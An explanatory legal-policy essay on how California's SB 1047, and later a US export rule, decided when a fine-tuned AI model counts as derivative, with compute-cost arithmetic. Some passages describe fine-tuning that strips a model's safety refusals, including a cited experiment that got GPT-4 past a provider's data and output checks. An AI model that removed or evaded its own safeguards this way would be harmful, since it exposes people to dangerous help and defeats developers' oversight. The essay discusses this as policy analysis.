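# When a Modified AI Model Counts as Derivative: Cost-Share Definitions and the Problem of Cheap Fine-Tuning

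## Changed models and the question of who answers for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers often let other people modify their models. A company spends months training a large model and then publishes it or sells access to it. Someone else trains it a little further, perhaps to draft legal letters or to stop it refusing requests. A law on powerful models has to settle whether responsibility for the result falls on the original developer, who first trained the model, or the modifier, who changed it.

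One legal approach is to treat the changed version as a derivative model and still attribute it to the original developer, on the ground that this developer bore most of the cost and did most of the work. But cost is a poor guide to effect. A modifier can spend a trivial sum and make a safe model dangerous, or spend a large sum and build what is really a new model on an old base. California legislators faced both cases in 2024 while drafting Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and their first definition of a derivative model handled neither.

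### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. The largest model in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion weights in 126 layers.

Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more likely. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Half of the text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and multilingual text.

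After this stage, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a poison. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and of refusals of dangerous requests. This training is one kind of safeguard, and a filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs is another.

Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure, but it starts from the weights of a trained model and usually uses far less data. The mathematics is the same whether the original developer or someone else does it. Because a model's refusals come from adjusting its weights, adjusting them further can remove the refusals.

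Who can make that adjustment depends on how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and fine-tune on their own or rented machines, with any data they like. The original developer may never learn of the change and cannot recall the files. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes the application, ChatGPT, from the model inside it, which was GPT-4o at the time. Any filters the developer ran as part of its application are not included with the downloaded weights.

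Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model and gives the customer access to it. The company can therefore inspect the data, test the changed model and cut the customer off, but its checks can be evaded. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, getting past checks on both the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. The paper also notes that a modifier who holds the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of a change than one who uses a fine-tuning service.

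Many people use each route. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which permits modification, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

### Counting the computing

A definition based on cost needs a unit. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers rarely count the operations one by one. They use an approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to a range of open models:

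training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for any given token, *UberWeb* counts only the active ones.

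Llama 3's largest version uses all of its weights every time, so the sum is simple:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figure for the training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4 percent higher. A corpus slightly larger than the rounded 15 trillion tokens would explain the gap. The same formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on as many tokens.

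Converting operations into dollars is less exact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for California legislators, describes a threshold in the bill that pairs 10^26 operations with $100 million of computing, which gives a rough rate of 10^18 operations per dollar. At that rate, Llama 3's largest version cost about $38 million to train. The two numbers were legal cut-offs, not a price quotation, and the answer can change several-fold with hardware efficiency and chip rental prices. The rate also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

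Still, the rate is accurate enough to show how far apart training and fine-tuning are. The committee cites OpenAI guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimates at roughly 200,000 tokens. Under the formula, fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama on that many tokens takes about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP and costs about fifty cents. Nobody could rent machines big enough for such a model for fifty cents, and a change in behaviour need not be dangerous. But the fine-tune uses one token for every 75 million in the original training, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

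### Removing safeguards and adding capability

A modifier can raise the risk from a model in two ways, and Williams and colleagues treat them separately.

Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its abilities intact. If a model learned something dangerous in its original training and was then trained to refuse to discuss it, the knowledge is still in the weights, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals. This can also happen by accident. Williams and colleagues report a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safety training of both open models and models accessed through a service.

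The second is to add capability. The modifier gives the model an ability it lacked or had only weakly, for example by training it on specialist data or teaching it to use a search engine. Some techniques, such as scaffolding, leave the weights unchanged. Scaffolding wraps the model in ordinary software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Williams and colleagues draw on a survey by Davidson and colleagues, who measured such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for many. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

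Those gains are on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and a model that scores higher is not necessarily more dangerous. But the gains do mean that a modifier's spending can badly understate how much it has changed the model. There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", possibly because harms are so hard to trace to a particular modification.

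### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It applied only to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models that could match their performance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records his reason for choosing that threshold. Average performance rises predictably with training compute, and the largest models of the day had probably used around 10^25 FLOP. Safety tests on those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so the next step up in scale seemed a prudent place to start testing. Industry opponents, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that size does not determine risk and that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

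The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the text that both houses passed in late August, dealt with extreme outcomes it called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. The duties fell mainly on developers. Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. It had to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue.

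Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected largely to how the bill determined which models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Because the bill never took effect, no court had to interpret its definitions.

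### The first definition and its errors

As introduced by Wiener, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (SB 1047, 2024) defined a derivative model as a model derived from another one. Its two examples were a "modified or unmodified copy" of a model and a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The California Legislature kept this wording when it amended the bill on 8 April.

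The bill's duties before and after training applied to a covered model "that is not a derivative model", so whoever made a derivative had nothing to certify, test or report. The original developer could comply in two ways. It could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, the bill's term for the ability to enable one of the extreme harms. Otherwise, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release. Those safeguards had to stop people from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative of it, and from using the model to create a derivative that did such harm.

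The definition did not limit how much training a modifier could add before a copy stopped being a copy. In spring 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who broadly favoured the bill, illustrated the consequence with a hypothetical company, Acme, that takes the largest Llama 3 model, then unreleased, and trains it with a further 10^27 FLOP. The result, Acme-5, is a generation ahead of the original model. Acme has used about 26 times as much training compute as Meta, which is more than 96 percent of the combined total and would cost roughly a billion dollars at the rate above. Acme-5 still counts as derivative because it is a modified copy of Llama 3, so Acme has no duties.

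It is unclear whether the duties would even have applied to Meta. The Llama model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, so only the vaguer test of similar performance could have made it a covered model. If it was not covered, nobody would have been responsible for the model produced by a billion-dollar training run. If it was, Meta would have been responsible for abilities that Acme paid for and built. Mowshowitz thought both outcomes were wrong, and that Acme should have the same duties as if it had trained Acme-5 from scratch, while Meta should have none.

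The AI researcher Quintin Pope considered the same gap from the original developer's side. He pointed out that someone could do to any open model, however harmless, what Acme did to Llama. The bill's wording supports his point, because a developer certifying a model as safe had to allow for "posttraining modifications", a term that covered additional training and set no limit on it. Even a developer certain that its model was useless to a weapon-maker could not know that nobody would ever take the weights and train them on weapons research with another 10^27 FLOP. Another commentator, who writes as xlr8harder, extended the argument, saying that a developer might not be able to safely release even untrained weights, which are just random numbers.

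Pope also tested the second half of the definition, the part about other software. He imagined that a developer releases a harmless model for writing emails, and fraudsters attach malware to the emails it writes. The combination looks like a derivative model, so Pope asked whether the developer would be liable. Mowshowitz answered that the bill's list of harms did not include ordinary fraud, since the damage had to come from something like an attack on critical infrastructure.

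The broader objection is harder to dismiss, although it applies less widely than Pope's phrasing suggests. A developer whose model fell below the covered-model threshold had no duties, whatever others built on its work. The duties were also qualified by the word "reasonable", and Mowshowitz expected regulators and courts to reject the absurd readings, but he saw no point in taking the chance. The word gives little protection to a company about to publish the weights of a very large model, because the company cannot be sure how a court will read it.

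In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found another loophole in the definition of a derivative. The definition covered unmodified copies and did not require that a derivative belong to anyone other than the original developer. A company could therefore train a covered model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware, and call the copy a derivative exempt from most of the bill. The California Legislature had already set a first limit on later training, at 25 percent of the original model's compute, but that limit did not apply to a copy with no added training. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

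That repair dealt with a developer's own copies. Acme-5 and Pope's harmless open model posed a different problem. In both cases the definition depended only on ancestry, which is the same after fifty cents of fine-tuning as after a billion dollars. The legislature first tried to solve this with a 25 percent limit, then replaced it with fixed amounts of computing and money. How much change should move responsibility from the original developer to the modifier, and in what unit should that change be measured?

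## The share test: who bore most of the cost

In May 2024, Mowshowitz proposed judging a modified model by effort instead of ancestry. He argued that it should count as derivative only if the original developer bore most of the cost and did most of the work. Under that rule, Acme-5 would be Acme's responsibility. He also described a model as derivative when its maker got a severe discount by starting from someone else's. Rules of this kind are share tests, and his two wordings would classify some models differently.

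Mowshowitz drafted a clause for the bill on further training of another developer's model. The resulting model would stop counting as a derivative once the modifier had used, or planned to use, more than a set percentage of the original training compute. He offered 10, 25 and 50 percent as candidates and preferred 25. A training run of more than 10^26 FLOP would also end derivative status, even if it fell below the set percentage. Beyond either threshold, the modifier would have all the duties of a covered model's developer, and the original developer would no longer be responsible.

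The wording about planning matters because several of SB 1047's duties applied before training began. A modifier that discovered only at the end of a run that it had crossed the threshold would already have missed the deadline for writing a safety protocol.

Nick Moran compared the bill to a ban on selling blank books, since a buyer can write anything in one, including a chemical weapons manual. Mowshowitz replied that most of the cost of a book lies in choosing and writing down the words. He accepted the comparison if a fine-tune cost about as much as the original training, but not if a small, cheap run on weapons manuals was enough, because the original developer had then supplied nearly everything.

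Charles Foster raised a case that no percentage threshold can resolve. Developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C combines the two for almost no money. The combination is therefore still derivative under a share test, and A may be held responsible for it. Mowshowitz proposed changing a different clause, which set the baseline for judging whether a model made a harm easier to cause. A would then be responsible only for help beyond what people could already get from models known to be safe.

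### The amendment of 5 June 2024

A month later, legislators adopted a share test in the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). That version kept the old definition of a derivative model but excluded any model, "including one combined with other software", whose fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, measured in integer or floating-point operations. A model whose fine-tuning took exactly 25 percent still counted as derivative.

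The test counted operations, so it measured cost only indirectly. Computing gets cheaper over time, so a modifier who trained two years after the original developer could reach 25 percent of the operations for much less than 25 percent of the money.

The change was one of several amendments that MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes as a response to industry groups. It reports that Wiener wanted the bill's requirements to fall on well-resourced developers without placing new burdens on startups. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to a narrower definition of a covered model, but called this change a big and very welcome fix, essentially the one he had suggested.

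Legislators left out the alternative limit of 10^26 FLOP, the reference to planned training, and any statement that the modifier would take over the duties. The last omission could have mattered a good deal. Suppose a modifier takes a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25. The result is no longer derivative, so the original developer has no responsibility for it. But the modifier has duties only if the result is a covered model, which under the June text required more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The modifier takes over those duties if the original training counts towards the totals. If only the modifier's own training counts, the model falls well short and nobody is responsible. The first reading is more natural because the original run helped train the model, but the text is ambiguous.

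The amendment also did not resolve part of Pope's complaint. To certify its model as safe and earn a "limited duty exemption", a developer still had to account for additional training of any size. The 25 percent threshold limited which modified models the original developer was responsible for, but not which modifications it had to consider when certifying its own model. Legislators did soften the standard of proof to "reasonable assurance", which they said meant neither full nor practical certainty.

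### The duty to inform modifiers

A modifier needs to know how much compute went into the original model to calculate a percentage of it. The June text therefore required the original developer to give modifiers enough information to work out whether their own training exceeded the threshold. The developer had to do this before putting a covered model into wide use in a form that others could fine-tune. Mowshowitz summarised the duty as telling modifiers how many operations had gone into the model, so that they could divide by four to get the threshold.

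An unmodified copy also counted as a derivative, so everyone who downloaded the weights had one. This is why the clause refers to people with access to "the derivative model", which might otherwise look like a mistake.

The duty applied only to developers of covered models that had no limited duty exemption. Anyone modifying a smaller model, or a large one that its developer had certified as safe, might have had to estimate the compute used to train it. This is easy for Llama 3 because Meta published the figure. For other models, a modifier could use the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token, but only if it knew how many tokens the developer had used.

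Successive modifiers would have found the test harder to apply. Suppose one modifier adds 20 percent to a model and passes it to another, who adds 20 percent more. The exclusion depended on how much fine-tuning the model had received and did not specify who had to do it. On its face, then, the 40 percent total makes the second modifier's model non-derivative, although neither modifier exceeded the threshold alone. To know this, the second modifier would need both the first modifier's figure and the original developer's, but the bill did not require the first modifier to disclose anything.

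### The arithmetic of shares

Let C be the training compute of the original model and r the modification ratio, the modifier's compute divided by C. The modifier has then spent rC, and the total is C + rC. The original developer's part of the total is:

C / (C + rC) = 1 / (1 + r)

| Modification ratio r | Original developer's part | Modifier's part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 91 percent | 9 percent |
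| 25 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| One third | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

The amendment's 25 percent is measured against the original developer's cost, not the total. A modifier exactly at the threshold has therefore supplied a fifth of the total, and the original developer four-fifths. The European Union's later threshold of one third works the same way and leaves the original developer with three-quarters of the total.

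If the modifier trains all the weights on ordinary text, the number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so r is the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones. Llama 3's largest version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would pass 25 percent after training it on 3.75 trillion more, almost 19 million times as many as in the fifty-cent fine-tune.

In ordinary English, "most of the work" means more than half, and the original developer has done more than half whenever r is below 1. The amendment set the threshold at 0.25. Mowshowitz explained the new rule by saying that if modifiers use less than 25 percent, "then you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences". But the original developer has also done most of the work when a modifier uses 50 or 90 percent, and the amendment released it from the consequences in those cases.

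Mowshowitz's other wording, about a severe discount, gives some support for the lower line. Assume that building the new model from scratch would have taken as much computing as the two runs together. A modifier at r = 1 has then used half of that computing, a discount of 50 percent, and a modifier at r = 0.25 has used a fifth, a discount of 80 percent. Few people would call 50 percent a severe discount on a training run, but 80 percent plausibly is. If the discount is what makes a model derivative, a line well below r = 1 makes sense.

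A better practical reason for a lower line is that the test is all or nothing. A modifier has no duties until r crosses the line, and then may have all of them. The higher the line, the more training a modifier can do without any duties. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, and a dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations, a line at r = 1 would let a modifier spend close to $100 million on computing before it had to write a safety protocol. A line at 25 percent would reduce that to $25 million.

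The lower line also makes the original developer's job more manageable. The June text required the developer to test its model by having outside experts fine-tune it to try to bring out hazardous capabilities. To test the largest permitted modification directly, those experts would need as much computing as the line allows, which is a quarter of the original training run at 25 percent and as much as the whole run at r = 1. Nobody would test every possibility that way, but a developer can say something meaningful about the effects of small changes to its model, and much less about the effects of doubling the training.

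If a modifier can transform a model for 1 percent of the original compute, a line at 25 percent misses the transformation, as does a line at 100 percent. This undercuts another argument for a lower line, which is that a modifier's operations can be worth more than the original developer's, as with the cheap techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

None of this is a reason to choose 25 percent over 20 or 40. Mowshowitz treated the number as negotiable and repeatedly said he was willing to "talk price".

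### Whether continued pretraining counts

The amendment counted only "fine-tuning", which many people associate with small jobs. Large modifications often include continued pretraining, in which the modifier resumes the original kind of training, usually on text from the field where it wants the model to improve. If continued pretraining did not count as fine-tuning, the 25 percent threshold would not have covered the largest modifications.

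The California Legislature defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights after its initial training by training it on new data. Continued pretraining fits that description. Mowshowitz thought the intention was clear but would have added a phrase to cover training in the style of pretraining "just in case".

The caution had some justification. Suppose an original developer publishes a half-trained model, and someone else finishes training it on the rest of the same dataset. Arguably, the initial training had not finished and the data is not new, so on a literal reading the second party has done no fine-tuning. The exclusion then does not apply, and the model remains a modified copy, however much computing went into it. A court would probably have resisted that conclusion, but with Mowshowitz's extra phrase it would not have needed to.

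Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, provides a real example of modification on this scale. In March 2026 users spotted references to Kimi in its new coding model, Composer 2, and Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25 percent of the total compute, so 1/(1 + r) is about a quarter and r is about 3. For the next version, Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, Cursor says its own work accounted for 85 percent of the compute, so r is about 5.7. Both values of r exceed every threshold that Mowshowitz considered, as well as the one set by a literal reading of "most".

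Cursor trained Composer 2 in two phases, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The first was continued pretraining on data weighted towards computer code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If a share test left out the first phase, its result would depend on how a company divided its budget between the two. A modifier that spent nearly all its budget on continued pretraining could do most of the work on a model while the original developer remained responsible for it.

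Reinforcement learning raises a smaller doubt about "new data", because much of what the model learns from is its own attempts. These probably count as new, since they did not exist before the modifier's run.

Composer 2 also shows how much a share test relies on figures that only the companies have. Moonshot knows what it spent on Kimi K2.5 and Cursor knows what it added, but someone has to combine the two figures to calculate the share. Cursor gave its estimate after users had worked out which model Composer 2 was built on.

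### Small and large originals

A share test measures the modifier's contribution against the original developer's, so the same percentage can be a trivial amount of computing or an enormous one. The table below applies the 25 percent threshold to five original models, again at 10^18 operations per dollar. The smallest is an invented model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens.

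| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | 25 percent line (FLOP) | Approximate cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 | 30 cents |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 | $180,000 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | $9.5 million |
| A model at SB 1047's compute threshold | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $25 million |
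| A model ten times larger | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $250 million |

The fifty-cent fine-tune adds negligibly to the training compute of the largest Llama 3, but its 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP would equal 41 percent of the compute used to train the smallest model in the table. A student would become the responsible party by spending fifty cents on that small model, while a company would not become responsible by spending $9 million on Llama.

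The share test did no harm to small models under SB 1047 because the bill had a size threshold. Neither the tiny original nor the student's version of it was a covered model, so nobody had any duties before or after the change. A law that used a share test without such a threshold would turn hobbyists into regulated developers. The share test also gives a sensible answer to xlr8harder's worry about untrained weights. Their training compute is zero, so any further training exceeds 25 percent of it.

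For the largest models, the size threshold makes no difference. A modifier could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, spend $24 million training it on virology, and have no duties. Responsibility would stay with the original developer, who may never have heard of the project, even though the modifier chose the data and could have tested the result.

The percentage is also a poor measure of what the modifier did. A modification run of 10^25 FLOP costs around $10 million. On the largest Llama 3, r is 26 percent and responsibility passes to the modifier. On a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same run gives an r of 10 percent and responsibility stays where it was, even though the data, method and cost can be identical. If anything, the second result is more worrying, because the modifier started from a more capable model.

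Mowshowitz's alternative limit of 10^26 FLOP would have helped only with the largest original models, those trained with more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, because only then does 25 percent of the original compute exceed his limit. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it would have cut the cost of reaching the threshold from about $250 million to about $100 million. It would not have affected the $24 million run, and legislators left it out.

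### A 25 percent line in US export controls

The same percentage appeared seven months later in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, but exempted published weights. The government later rescinded it.

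The exemption for published weights created the Acme-5 problem in a new setting. A company could download an open-weight model, train it much further, keep the new weights secret, and claim that they were exempt because of where they came from. The bureau wanted to leave ordinary fine-tuning alone without allowing that. It therefore exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training came to more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first number as 2 × 10^25. The control itself has 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the general threshold.)

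This is only partly a share test. The reference amount was the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced one whose weights were public. It did not depend on the training compute of the model that the modifier had started from, so starting from a small model did not lower the threshold. If the reference amount was 2 × 10^26, the threshold was 5 × 10^25 for every modifier.

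The bureau's "whichever was higher" also reverses Mowshowitz's "whichever was lower". He used a fixed number to cap the threshold, so that it would catch enormous runs on enormous originals. The bureau used one to set a minimum, so no run costing less than about $25 million could end a model's exemption. When the bureau issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the minimum may well have been the part that applied in practice.

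The bureau also counted the original training towards the modified model's total, a question California's amendment had left open. Its definition of "operations" included both pretraining and any later training, such as fine-tuning. A modifier that lost the exemption therefore could not avoid the 10^26 threshold by arguing that its own run was too small.

A purer share test appeared elsewhere in the rule, which is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The test applied to data-centre operators approved to receive large numbers of advanced chips. Without further permission, these operators could not train a controlled model outside a list of mostly allied countries, or for companies based outside those countries. But they could fine-tune one if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original.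 Every controlled model took at least 10^26 operations to train, so the allowance was always at least about $25 million of computing.

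## Fixed thresholds in computing and money

The 25 percent rule lasted only a few weeks before the California Assembly replaced it, in June 2024, with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for every covered model. In July, Orrick (2024) wrote that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that many operations would create a new covered model. Foley & Lardner (2024) explained the same month that a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations remained a derivative, as did a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning.

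A modifier above the threshold therefore had the same duties as a company that trained a covered model from scratch, starting with a safety protocol before training began. Below the threshold, the modifier had no duties, and the original developer had to guard against harm from the derivative. The new wording also fixed a gap in the 5 June text, under which a heavily modified model could stop being a derivative without clearly becoming a covered model.

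### A number that ignores the original model

The new figure is 30 percent of the 10^26 operations an original model needs, at minimum, to be covered. The threshold therefore changed little for the smallest covered models but fell steeply for larger ones, as the table shows using a rate of 10^18 operations per dollar.

| Original model (FLOP) | Old line, 25 percent | New line | New line as a modification ratio |
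|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $25 million | $30 million | 30 percent |
| 3 × 10^26 | $75 million | $30 million | 10 percent |
| 10^27 | $250 million | $30 million | 3 percent |

A fixed threshold is easier to apply because a modifier only has to count its own operations and know whether the original was a covered model. It no longer needs to know how many operations the original developer used. Identical training runs on covered models of different sizes are also classified the same way, which they were not under the share test.

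But the new rule no longer assigns responsibility to whoever bore most of the cost. A modifier that adds 3 percent to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP takes over the duties for the modified model, although the original developer supplied 97 percent of the computing. The better justification is that anyone who can spend $30 million on a training run can also afford to test the result, and is more directly involved with it than the original developer. This justification depends on the modifier's resources and would hold whatever the original model had cost.

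The $24 million virology run described earlier still fell below the line.

### The $10 million floor

In August 2024 Wiener added a second condition, based on cost. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing would not be a developer and would have no obligations. Under the final text, which AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

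The dollar floor mattered mainly because a state agency might later lower the compute threshold. From January 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount, as Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, pointed out. If the agency had cut the fine-tuning threshold to 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million at the rate above, someone who spent $2 million modifying a model would have crossed it and still had no duties. Calvin presented this as protection for open-source developers, who could rely on the exemption whatever a future regulator decided.

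The same feature would have limited the agency if cheap fine-tunes turned out to be the main danger. The agency could have lowered the number of operations, but only the legislature could have brought in modifiers who spent less than $10 million.

### Runs by several modifiers

Another August change dealt with models that several parties fine-tune in turn. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already received. If earlier runs counted, a hobbyist could cross the threshold by adding a few dollars to what others had spent. Calvin explained that a modifier would have obligations only after doing the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning itself.

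Suppose one company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a covered model and publishes the result, and an unrelated company then adds another 2 × 10^25. Together they have added 4 × 10^25 operations, but neither company counts as a developer.

The obvious way to exploit this is to split one large run among several companies. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to prevent that. The bill also defined a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so three firms that agreed to do a third of a run each would have counted as one person and crossed the threshold. The Attorney General would still have had to prove the agreement. That would be easy for three subsidiaries of one company and much harder for volunteers who each improve a shared model in public, with a common aim but no contract or fixed plan.

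The rule protected the second company in the example, but it may also have released the original developer from responsibility. The definition of a derivative still counted all the fine-tuning a copy had received, as the 5 June text had. Under a literal reading, a copy with 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning was no longer a derivative, even though no modifier had become its developer.

### A slip in the definition of a derivative

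The August amendments seem to have introduced a more serious error. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" was more than $10 million. The drafters had used nearly the same cost phrase to define a new covered model, where it makes sense, but in the definition of a derivative it has the following result.

| Fine-tuning run | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost of more than $10 million |
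|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Derivative |
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

The fifty-cent fine-tune belongs in the upper left cell. On a literal reading it was not a derivative, though it plainly had been one in July. The lower left cell was empty in practice in 2024 because that much computing cost far more than $10 million, but models would have entered it as prices fell.

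Hardly anyone can have intended this. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, assumed that a fine-tune was a derivative unless it was too large to be one. Inside Global Tech read the clause in yet another way, with 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative. The drafters probably meant to include every fine-tune that failed either of the two conditions for a new covered model. A court could well have read the clause that way, given the bill's purpose.

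Even under the literal reading, the original developer could not have ignored small changes. Its safety protocol had to describe how it tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards. The protocol also had to address the chance that someone would use the model to create another covered model. The developer therefore had to consider modifications above and below the threshold, including those for which a modifier would be responsible.

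### What $10 million buys

Because a modifier had to meet both conditions, only the harder one to meet mattered. The two are equivalent when a dollar buys 3 × 10^18 operations, since $10 million then buys exactly 3 × 10^25. If a dollar buys fewer operations, any run of 3 × 10^25 operations already costs more than $10 million, so only the computing threshold matters. If a dollar buys more, a run can pass 3 × 10^25 operations and still cost less than $10 million, so only the spending threshold matters.

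The rate depends on the chip, how well the modifier uses it, and the rent:

operations per dollar = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600 ÷ rent per hour

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the B200, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15, and twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. The table assumes that a run achieves 40 percent of the peak. It uses round, illustrative rental prices of $3 an hour for an H100 in 2024 and $4 an hour for a B200 in 2026. Actual prices vary considerably with the provider and contract length.

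| Chip and number format | Operations per dollar | What $10 million buys (FLOP) | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, at $3 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 4.8 × 10^24 | $63 million |
| B200, 16-bit, at $4 | 8.1 × 10^17 | 8.1 × 10^24 | $37 million |
| B200, 8-bit, at $4 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| Point where the conditions meet | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 | $10 million |

On these assumptions, $10 million buys between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2024, and the number of operations is still the deciding test. The $10 million floor would start to matter for 8-bit training if the rent of a B200 fell to about $2.16 an hour, and for 16-bit training if it fell to about $1.08. Half of the gain in the third row comes from the number format. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision, so a modifier that switched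 from 16-bit to 8-bit training would have performed the same number of operations for about half the money.

As computing gets cheaper, the dollar condition starts to determine coverage sooner for original models than for fine-tuned ones. The two conditions for original models, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide at 10^18 operations per dollar. In the third row, 10^26 operations cost only $62 million, so a new model would have needed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations to be covered, while the fine-tuning threshold stayed at 3 × 10^25.

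The timing of each cost assessment would also have mattered, because developers would have assessed a model's cost when its training began, and modifiers would have assessed a fine-tune's cost when the fine-tuning began. A model that cost $100 million in 2024 would have stayed covered even as computing got cheaper. If a dollar one day bought 10^19 operations, $10 million would buy 10^26, as many as the smallest covered models originally took to train. A modifier could then have doubled such a model's training compute without taking on any duties. The $10 million threshold would also have risen with consumer prices each year from 2026, allowing slightly more fine-tuning without duties.

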